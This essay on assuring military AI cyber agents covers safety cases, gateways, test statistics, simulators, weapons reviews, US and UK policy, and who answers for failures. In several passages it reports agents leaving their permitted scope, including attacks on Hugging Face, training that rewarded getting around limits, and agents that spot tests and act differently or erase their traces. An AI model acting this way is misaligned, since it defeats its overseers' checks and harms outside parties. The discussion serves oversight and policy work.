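| The gateway blocks forbidden actions | Tests of each kind of action on each kind of machine, and attacks by a hostile team | A permitted service that leads somewhere else |
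| The agent rarely tries to leave its scope | Runs on a cyber range with a record of every attempt | An agent that recognises the range |
| Staff can stop a violation in time | Unannounced drills on the night shift | Staff who approve alerts unread |
| The agent in use is the one that testers examined | Digital fingerprints of the model, tools and settings | An update nobody reported |

The case should rely on the gateway as much as possible. The gateway is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and their results remain valid when the model changes. But it can't determine what a file contains, so the case that the system obeys the ban on opening personal files depends mainly on the agent's own behaviour, which is much harder to establish.

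The last column matters as much as the evidence. For example, OpenAI's internal software store was a permitted service that provided a route to the internet, and someone paid to find flaws in the argument might have noticed that route.

Because some safety cases will fail, a standard needs a rule for handling them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) says that assurance is harder for AI than for traditional software and tells teams not to adopt AI where the remaining uncertainty is too risky. The ministry's cover note says that many of the supporting tools are still in development and calls the directive an "aiming point".

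### How many clean runs

If an agent leaves its scope in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of such a good record. This value is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent test runs without a violation, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need about 300 clean runs to claim a rate below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

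An army can afford 3,000 runs. If the average run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run did on AISI's hardest range, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take 19 days on 100 copies of the range. Those runs would cover one version of one agent doing one kind of job.

A violation rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs, and a busy unit might handle that many alerts in a month. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require a rate of about 1 in 20,000, and testers would need about 58,000 runs without a violation to support that rate.

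Testers who see one violation in about 4,700 runs can still claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. But developers will be tempted to fix the fault and start counting again, and the fix may do nothing. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. If a team makes ten such attempts, with ineffective fixes in between, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one series without a violation. The safety case should therefore include every series of tests, even those that were abandoned.

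In AISI's tests of July 2026, 10 of 122 runs contained violations. That is a rate of 8.2 per cent, with a usual 95 per cent interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 per cent. This interval assumes that the runs were independent, but some of them influenced others. If the runs fell into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the interval would widen to between 3 and 22 per cent. The correlation of 0.3 is invented for illustration, but the influence between runs must widen the interval to some degree.

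The total also doesn't show that five of the models had no violations. But even if those five behaved alike, their 44 runs would only support an upper bound of about 7 per cent on their violation rate.

### When the calculation fails

The 3/n rule is valid only if operations resemble the test runs. An opponent who has found an input that reliably causes a violation will use it, and operations will then differ from the tests. More ordinary test runs won't help, because the opponent chooses the conditions.

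The rule also assumes that the agent doesn't change, so the count starts again when developers retrain or replace the model.

Worst of all, the agent may realise that it is being tested. A range can give itself away through tidy machine names, empty mailboxes or a text that is obviously there to be found. Suppose an agent leaves its scope in 1 in 50 real runs but never does so when it recognises a test, and suppose it recognises 99 per cent of range runs. The probability that it completes 3,000 range runs without a violation is

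(1 − 0.01 × 0.02)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55 per cent.

Testers would then more likely than not certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 for an agent that is 20 times worse.

An agent may also take more liberties when it believes it is in an exercise, so the test would overstate how often it commits violations. Since testers don't know the direction of the error, they can't correct for it by adding a safety margin. They can give an agent the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once on a copy of a working network with realistic traffic. If the violation rates differ, the agent's beliefs about being tested affect its behaviour, and the range results need other evidence to support them. Equal rates don't rule out such an effect, because the agent may have recognised both runs as tests.

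### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Researchers who build defensive agents mostly use simulations, which are far cheaper than ranges. The best known is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source program in which a "blue" agent defends a network against a "red" one. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) explains that CybORG has a fast simulated mode for training and a second mode that uses virtual machines.

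The CAGE challenges are public contests built on CybORG. The first two were set in a small company network and the third in a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). In the fourth, several agents defend a large organisation.

Most entrants use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from a score. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical scheme, in which the agent loses two points when the attacker takes over a machine, loses one for restoring a machine and gains a tenth of a point for taking no action. Such a score can give a clerk's laptop the same weight as an operational server, and an agent will exploit that if doing so raises its total.

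The second challenge became a standard test, but researchers have since found many problems with it. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that its attacker could follow only three fixed strategies, one of which began with full knowledge of the network. *CybORG++* (2024) identifies defensive actions that did not work as intended. For example, the software treated a decoy for one program as a decoy for another. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) observes that the defending agent lacks many of the actions available to human defenders. An agent could therefore do well on the test by learning the attacker's three strategies and exploiting the simulator's faults.

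CAGE scores have a more basic problem as evidence for the claim about scope, because a CAGE agent picks its moves from a fixed list of defensive actions and has no way to attack an outsider or open a personal file. Its score is evidence of how well it defends, but not of whether an agent with free use of a command line would stay within limits.

### From simulation to a working network

Drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning a network into something an agent can learn from, in which the agent has a limited view, a list of actions, time steps and a score.

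A perfect copy of the network would close the virtualisation gap but leave other differences between simulation and real defence. Some simulators tell the agent which machines an attacker controls, which no real defender can simply look up. Workshop participants called these "magic" observations. Many simulators also make attacker and defender take turns, while a real attacker keeps acting during the minutes a defender needs to isolate a server.

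Agents can be made to work outside a simulator, but it takes effort. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, tried to move an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues report that the attempt had some success but was a significant engineering challenge.

The most informative trial took place on a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained two agents in simulation and had them defend a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours for each attempt. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network, and was penalised for each break-in and each outage it caused. The researchers ran 134 attempts in all and gave the same job to five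 people with experience of analysing logs.

These are the average costs when simulated employees were also using the network. Lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker heading for one target | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that reacts to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on clean data | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with some false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
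| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The better agent beat the fixed rule, so some of what it learned in simulation carried over. But against the attacker heading for one target, doing nothing led to a lower total penalty than using any of the automated defenders. The better agent prevented about 1,200 points' worth of break-ins by that attacker but caused about 4,200 points' worth of outages. False alarms caused most of the trouble. Adding simulated employees raised the automated defenders' penalties against that attacker by 80 to 109 per cent, because ordinary work set off alerts. Testers would have missed much of this on a range without users.

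The British ministry allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. Neither agent here would have met that standard. But five people are a small sample, and the scoring penalised outages heavily. A unit that cared more about secrecy than about keeping machines running might rank the defenders differently. The agents were also small networks trained for one job, so the result doesn't transfer directly to agents built on language models. It is better evidence for the practice of putting human operators, a simple rule and no defence at all through the same test as the agent.

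### Attacking teams

A range run shows how an agent handles the conditions its designers anticipated, and a hostile team looks for conditions they missed. If the team gets the agent to disconnect a server even once, it has refuted the claim that the agent won't. If the team fails, the strength of that evidence depends on who tried, for how long and with what access.

The choice of attacker can affect test results more than anything else. When Nyberg and colleagues varied the attacker, the presence of users and the layout of the network, the attacker had the largest effect on every defender's results. "The agent passed red-team testing" is therefore of little use to a commander without a description of the attackers and what they had to work with. An example of a useful finding is "Six people with a copy of the model and its list of limits worked for four weeks and found no way past the gateway."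 A commander can compare that with the people, time and access an enemy could have.

The people who built the agent shouldn't choose all the tests. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a final check using data that developers have not used for training or tuning, and expects a separate team to run it. It also requires tests at and beyond the edges of the agent's permitted conditions. To check that the agent stays within its scope, these should include tasks that can't be done within the rules, since impossible exercises led to much of the misconduct at OpenAI.

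### Running beside humans

Testers can also run an agent on the live network without giving it authority to act. The agent receives the same alerts as the analysts and records what it would do, while the analysts make the decisions. This addresses some of the weaknesses of a range, because the users, traffic and badly documented old servers are real, and the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested.

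If the laptop agent makes 40 proposals a day, it will make 3,000 in 75 days. If none of them fall outside its scope, the unit has some evidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 proposals would. This evidence is weaker than 3,000 independent runs would provide, because one faulty update can trigger 200 nearly identical proposals. Analysts also have to judge which proposals were right, and they may be wrong.

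The trial doesn't show what effects the agent's proposed actions would have had. If the agent proposes disconnecting a laptop and the analyst declines, the laptop stays connected and the next alert reflects the analyst's choice. The trial therefore tests single decisions well but long chains of decisions badly. For example, it would not reveal that an agent responds to a failed disconnection by trying something more drastic. The agent may also face no serious attacks in 75 quiet days.

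The method is even more limited for offence. An agent could follow a human team's operation and suggest each next command, but once the team runs a different command, the agent's later suggestions are for a different operation from the one it would have run.

### Records from use

Records from real operations are the best check on whether earlier tests predicted how the system behaves, because only real operations involve real opponents. The British Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor both the system's performance and its surroundings during use, since conditions can move outside those tested even if the system itself doesn't change. For example, a unit that moves its files to a new cloud service changes the network on which the system's safety case depends.

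Blocked attempts are especially valuable evidence because they show the unit how often the agent tries forbidden actions, and they cause no harm. If the gateway stops 12 such actions in 10,000 alerts, a rise to 60 after an update is a reason to withdraw the agent's authority before one gets through.

Operational records are also biased, because commanders give new agents easy work. A first year without failures may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will handle the harder work that follows. The number of operations matters as much as the number of failures. Lieutenant General Eubank gave an assurance that none of his agents had strayed. This would support a rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the agents had completed about 3,000 comparable missions and the log would have caught any straying.

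There may be hardly any records for offensive agents. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, in the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, note that states usually build a cyber capability for one operation and that the capability is unlikely to report back afterwards. Nearly all the evidence would then have to be gathered before launch.

### Weapons reviews

While a safety case addresses whether a system behaves as required, a weapons review determines whether a state may lawfully use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, and again when it substantially modifies the weapon or takes on new treaty obligations that affect it. Reviewers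 consider the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to consider every possible misuse.

The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, reviews weapons under its own policy. According to the Lieber Institute, the Defense Department's law of war manual requires a legal review before the department acquires a cyber weapon, and an Army regulation covers development, purchase and fielding. Under the manual, not all cyber capabilities are weapons, so some may never get this review. The department's directive on autonomous weapons also calls for legal reviews, including of modified systems, but Liivoja and Väljataga point out that its drafters deliberately left out cyber capabilities.

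The laptop agent probably wouldn't need a weapons review under either system, because it isn't meant to damage anything. It could still cut off a headquarters, and only the safety case would cover that risk.

### Whether the agent or its tools are the weapon

An offensive agent might consist of a language model, a scanner, a program that collects passwords, a program that stops services and another that erases the agent's traces. The model decides which service to stop and when, but a reviewer looking for the part that does harm would choose the program that stops services.

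Tattersall and Copeland describe several ways a state could decide which parts of an agent to review. It could review everything essential to the agent's normal use, only the parts that directly carry out an attack, or only the parts that engage a legal duty. It could also borrow a method from aviation software and review any part whose failure could cause serious harm.

This last approach suits AI agents best. It would cover both the scanner, which can disrupt equipment in a power station, and the program that erases traces. Tattersall and Copeland note that code for wiping a target's operating system may look very similar to code for removing the attacker's own files, though a traditional review might examine only the wiping code. An agent can run either kind of code on the wrong disk. It therefore makes sense to review the model, its tools and its gateway as one system.

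Reviews of ordinary weapons presume that the soldiers who use them will choose lawful targets. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails when software makes part of the choice, so reviewers must also test how the software chooses. They propose five steps:

1. Check the code and the training data.
2. Run the system against an isolated copy of the target machine.
3. Run it on a cyber range, with other machines and users.
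4. Add a scale model of the physical equipment.
5. Test it in a live environment where possible, probably without the harmful part.

A failure at one step sends the system back to an earlier one. The sequence is sound, but Tattersall and Copeland wrote in 2021, and checking the code reveals much less about a language model than about Stuxnet. An agent may also write the harmful program during the operation, when no reviewer can see it. Tattersall and Copeland would still allow a review in such cases if the program's effects are predictable or can be limited. Predicting the effects is rarely realistic when an agent writes its own code, so the lawyers would mostly examine the limits.

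### When an update needs a new review

For conventional software, reviewers can ask which part has changed. Tattersall and Copeland give the example of a capability that uses a flaw in a program to get into a network. If its makers switch to a newer flaw, and the effect and the target stay the same, a state may decide that the weapon isn't new. If they change how the capability spreads, how it does harm or what it attacks, it needs further review.

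Retraining a language model doesn't fit this scheme, because it can alter every behaviour at once. A model that learns to recognise a new kind of server may become worse at avoiding hospitals. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and because of it the British ministry requires teams to test old behaviours as well as new ones after an update. In the Lieber Institute's article on offensive operations, Pouw and Pijpers ask whether Article 36 reviews can work at all for systems whose behaviour may change after the review. Tattersall and Copeland expect reviews to become continuous for systems that learn in use, with a new review after any non-trivial change, but they leave states to decide what counts as trivial.

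When a system changes, a standard could require repeating the checks whose results the change invalidates. A new address on the target list doesn't invalidate the test results, though someone must check the address. A new gateway would require repeating the gateway tests and the simulated attacks on it. A retrained or replacement model would require repeating the cyber range tests, the simulated attacks and the trial period alongside humans. If an agent that could only read data gains a tool that can delete it, lawyers should review the agent again, even if the model hasn't changed.

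Repeating every test after each retraining would be slow, so the tests could be run in stages. Three hundred clean runs would show within days that the new version hasn't become drastically worse, by bounding its failure rate at 1 in 100. The new version could then make proposals for analysts to approve while the remaining 2,700 runs continue and the old version keeps its authority to act alone. An agent that changes its own model during operations would never complete the tests, so it would have to save what it learns for the next version or work without that authority.

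## Current rules and who answers for a failure

The US Department of Defense already requires much of this evidence for autonomous weapons, including realistic tests against an adapting opponent and a new review when the software changes substantially. However, these requirements don't apply to cyber agents. The current version of the policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" in its opening section.

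### Why the directive leaves out cyber

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It already excluded cyber capabilities. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, explains why in his book *Army of None* (2018). The drafters expected any new policy on autonomy to struggle to get through the Pentagon, and thought that involving everyone with a stake in cyber operations would probably prevent its approval. They didn't think autonomous cyber weapons were unimportant.

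This explains the choice made in 2012, but it does not show that cyber agents need fewer checks than drones. Both versions of the directive do mention cyberattacks as one of the things that can make a weapon fail.

### What including cyber would change

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or request instructions. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

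Deleting the exclusion would send fewer cyber agents to these officials than one might expect. The directive has other exceptions, and this is how they would probably apply:

| Agent | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts for intruders on the army's own network | Not a weapon system | No |
| Disables only the servers named in its order | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Chooses for itself which fuel servers to disable | Autonomous, but uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
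| Chooses for itself which industrial controls to sabotage, with a risk to life | Autonomous | Yes |

The agents in the middle two rows would still have to meet the directive's general rules on testing, human judgement and operator controls, which would be a gain. The agent in the first row would not be covered even by those rules, although it could cut off a headquarters by mistake. A revision that only deleted the words about cyberspace would therefore change nothing for most defensive agents.

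### The American rules that remain

The exclusion doesn't affect the law of armed conflict or the legal review that the department's manual requires for cyber weapons. The department's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020, also require its AI in general to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, so a cyber agent that ignores its stop command would violate the principle.

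The department turned these principles into six tenets in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether projects follow them. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

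Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But a cyber agent excluded from the binding directive is governed by softer rules like these, and a small office is supposed to promote them across the whole department.

A newer, binding instruction took effect on 8 September 2026 and makes development teams fully accountable for code that AI writes for them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must treat such code as unverified, have a person approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety, and record the models and versions they used. The instruction concerns software development, and it is unclear whether it covers a program that an agent writes during an operation. If it does, the agent would have to wait for a human reviewer before running the program.

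### Memorandum 11

President Trump set a new policy for AI in the military and the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, covers every AI technology these agencies adopt, so it includes cyber agents. It has four "pillars":

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
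- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission demands it.
- **Assurance.** Their AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate in accordance with law and policy.
- **Accountability.** They may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

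The assurance pillar comes closest to a safety standard, but its definitions are loose. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit, so an officer who reads a log each morning might satisfy it even if the agent's attacks last ten minutes. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended conditions. Its definition doesn't mention an opponent searching for an input that makes the agent fail, although the pillar separately requires security measures and testing.

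Other parts of the memorandum could make this wording more precise. The secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standardised methods for testing AI. A joint strategy on risk management, with baseline security practices, was due the same day. For cyber agents, the testing methods may matter more than any change to Directive 3000.09, because the directive covers only weapons. But the memorandum provides for publishing the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

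The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military case for this is strong, because if a company could switch off a defensive agent during an attack, so could anyone who had broken into the company.

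But the rule also removes a possible safeguard. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it ran them itself. When an agent is in military service, the armed force must be able to shut it down without the supplier's help. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault must also get approval before it changes the model. Contracts should therefore require the supplier to report such faults at once and the government to respond within hours.

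Memorandum 11 repeals National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the new policy as reversing multiple oversight requirements from the Biden years. The White House budget office and a committee responsible for national security systems had 90 days to issue a replacement policy on how agencies govern their use of AI.

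### The overdue revision

The memorandum gave the secretary of defense the same 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. No revised text appeared to be public by early December, though the department could have finished one without publishing it.

The memorandum calls for an update that accounts for the rapid development of AI and ensures the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It does not order the department to include cyber capabilities, so the department could comply and keep the existing exclusion.

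Most of the public argument has been about physical weapons. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could weaken safeguards against friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an accident, so that an ally closes its bases to American forces. An adversary could do the same with a cyber agent, for example by luring an American agent into an ally's hospital network and then publicising the damage. None of Gallego's six questions is specifically about cyber capabilities.

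The department's newest institution for autonomy, a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, also focuses on machines that move. It should reach initial readiness by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which in practice means drones and robots. If the officials who revise the directive have the same machines in mind, they could leave cyber agents out for the same reason as in 2012, which is that including them makes the job harder.

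### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, four months before the rule on suppliers, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides how military customers may use a model. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law on surveillance hadn't caught up with what AI can do. Pentagon officials replied that law and policy already governed both matters, and that a private company must not be able to veto military decisions. When the two sides failed to agree, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

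The evidence from the following months is mixed. Memorandum 11 requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the new policy. It doesn't name Anthropic, and it allows waivers of up to a year. In May the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to allow their models on classified systems. But Just Security mentions reporting from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. If that is right, the dispute didn't end all cooperation, and the exception for autonomous weapons may not have covered this work.

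Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need updating because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. An agent that decides for itself which servers to wipe seems to be one in the ordinary sense of the term, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 doesn't treat it as one. A contract that bans "fully autonomous weapons" without defining them could therefore be read as either allowing or forbidding such an agent.

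The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make military decisions. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a supplier rarely knows the facts of an operation. However, "any lawful purpose" protects people only as far as the law does, and the most detailed American policy has an exception for cyber agents. Anthropic's point about reliability is also different from a veto, just as a manufacturer that marks a crane with a load limit isn't deciding what its customer may build. A supplier that has seen its model fail at a task should be able to write that limit into the contract, and the armed force should have to produce its own test results before exceeding it.

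### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent exclusion. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, JSP 936, applies to AI in general, and its section on scope does not mention cyber operations. Its examples of covered systems range from software that recognises objects in surveillance images to language models for personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. An agent that defends or attacks networks fits the included examples much better than the excluded ones.

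JSP 936 binds all Ministry of Defence staff, including policy makers and end users, from the first research to a system's retirement. It distinguishes what they "must" do from what they "should" do. However, the National Cyber Force also draws its people from the intelligence services, so the directive binds only some of those who might run an offensive agent.

Before using an AI system, a team must identify everyone the system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. It must define the conditions in which the system will operate and limit the system's behaviour, for example by restricting where, when and how it acts. Each use gets a rating for the risk that remains after the safeguards, and the highest-rated uses may need a minister's approval. The team must state who is ultimately responsible in each context of use, and check this again whenever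 the context changes, such as when a defensive agent is moved from office laptops to a fuel depot.

A cover note to the British directive explains that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so the ministry publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. This suits cyber operations but relies heavily on each team's judgement. A team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, provided the team assesses and manages the additional risk. The American Directive 3000.09 gives teams less room to do this because three named officials must approve or refuse a weapon. The strongest safeguards for a cyber agent would combine the scope of the British directive with the American review.

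JSP 936 also quotes NATO's definition of autonomy, under which a system composes and selects its own courses of action to reach a goal. An AI agent on a network meets that definition. In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including accountability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, but each country has to turn these general commitments into its own rules. The European Union's AI Act doesn't supply those rules, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

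### Companies that hack for the government

The newest American rules on offensive operations concern private firms. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which creates a programme for vetted companies to attack foreign criminal groups. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the companies act under the direction, control and oversight of the federal government, and that part of the policy is in a classified annex. The programme is for law enforcement and isn't run by the armed forces, but it matters here because the memorandum doesn't rule out AI agents, and a company could sell the same agent to both the programme and the military.

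Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) describes the main limits on these companies' operations. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a criminal group's systems to collect information. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys those systems. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must approve either kind in writing. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted an American, or a system in the United States, must stop and report this immediately. Every company must also put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaches its contract.

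Written approval, a ceiling on harm and a duty to stop would all belong in a military standard, but each has a weakness when an agent does the work. The duty to stop begins only when someone notices the mistake. Foreign criminals often rent servers in the United States, and an agent moving quickly through such servers could do the damage before anyone notices. The ceiling covers death, injury and force between states, so an operation that wiped the records of a thousand small businesses on a shared server might stay below it. The bond is also small compared with the possible losses, at about 0.04 per cent of the $2.3 billion that six companies lost to NotPetya.

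The memorandum left much of the programme to be settled later. The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to agree on operating procedures with the Homeland Security Council, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. The procedures were to include a way to prevent clashes with military and intelligence operations. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum lacks details that "will make or break the effort". Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and about victims blaming the wrong party. Both dangers grow if a company's AI agent chooses its own steps, because the directors would be approving an operation whose steps nobody had planned.

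### The responsibility gap

Suppose an army sends an AI agent to disable the server of an enemy fuel depot. The depot is well defended, so the agent goes in through the network of a water company in a neutral country, which nobody ordered it to do. It then hides its route by deleting records, including some that control the pumps. A town has no water for three days, and four hospital patients die.

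Some philosophers think that nobody would deserve blame for these deaths. Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of the argument about robots in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to a cyber agent, it runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The agent chose its own route, which neither its commander nor its developers controlled or could have foreseen.
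3. The agent can't deserve blame, because it is a program that nobody can meaningfully punish.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the deaths.
5. An armed force shouldn't use a weapon if nobody would deserve blame for the deaths it wrongly causes.

It follows that armed forces shouldn't use such agents. Answering this by blaming the agent would be a mistake, since the third premise is hard to deny for today's systems.

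The second premise is much weaker. The commander couldn't have foreseen that the agent would enter this water company, but he could have foreseen that an agent facing a well-defended target might go through someone else's network. Agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, and AISI's tests produced more cases that month. A commander could have pleaded surprise in 2020, but one who now releases an agent without a gateway that blocks access to other networks is taking a known risk, and he controls whether that gateway is in place.

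### Commanders

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who didn't order a subordinate's war crime is still criminally liable for it if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. This doctrine is hard to apply to an AI agent because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a program can't have criminal intent.

The commander's own decision to launch is simpler to judge. If he knew the agent would probably hit the water company and went ahead, he could be guilty of a war crime himself. If he was merely careless, a conviction is less likely, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, but national military law can still punish him for neglecting his duty. This gap in international criminal law also exists for conventional weapons, such as when a careless artillery officer shells the wrong village.

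The opposite danger is that blame falls on whoever was closest to the failure. An analyst who has to approve 180 proposals an hour will eventually approve a disastrous one, and her name will be in the log. JSP 936 guards against this by stating that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". It requires the ministry to identify the people responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. Memorandum 11 uses the word "accountability", but its sentence on commanders' responsibility refers to free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not to people abroad whom an agent harms.

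### States

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. If the agent's intrusion violated the neutral country's rights, the army's government owes reparation whether or not any officer was at fault. A state also answers for people who act under its direction or control, including the companies in the August programme. Because the memorandum keeps the operations under federal control, it would be difficult for the United States to deny responsibility for them.

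In law, this reply closes the gap in most cases, because it doesn't require showing that a particular person was at fault. In practice, the neutral country first has to prove whose agent it was, which is hard when the agent has deleted the records. Russia was publicly blamed for NotPetya and still didn't compensate the victims. Reparation also doesn't place blame on the people who took the risk. Taxpayers pay for it, and a defender of the argument can fairly object that those people may lose nothing.

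The case is harder if an enemy took control of the agent and steered it into the water company's systems. The army's government could argue that this was the enemy's act, but it might still have to answer for failing to secure a tool it knew others could take over.

### Suppliers

The company that trained the model may know more about its faults than anyone in the army. OpenAI found, for example, that its training had rewarded agents for getting around limits. Making suppliers pay for harm would give them a reason to look for such faults and disclose them.

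American law gives military suppliers considerable protection. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A general-purpose language model probably doesn't have "reasonably precise specifications", since nobody specifies most of what it learns. Its supplier might therefore lose this defence, or the courts might adapt it. The warning requirement is the most useful part for a safety standard because it gives suppliers a legal incentive to hand over bad test results.

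A supplier that Memorandum 11 bars from disabling or changing its model without permission can argue that it shouldn't pay for harm that occurs while it waits for an answer. If an army downloads an open-weight model and retrains it, there may be no supplier to sue. Because the army has then taken over the developer's role, it should also bear the developer's share of the responsibility.

### Finding the decision that went wrong

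An inquiry into the deaths in the neutral country would look for the human decision that made them possible. These are some of the things it might find:

| Finding | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The gateway let the agent connect to networks outside the target list | The official who approved the agent for use |
| The unit installed an update without repeating the tests | The officer who released the update |
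| The supplier knew that the model tended to leave its limits and kept quiet | The supplier |
| The analyst had 20 seconds to review each proposal | The commander who set the staffing |
| Every check was sound, and no test had hinted at such behaviour | No individual, though the state may owe reparation |

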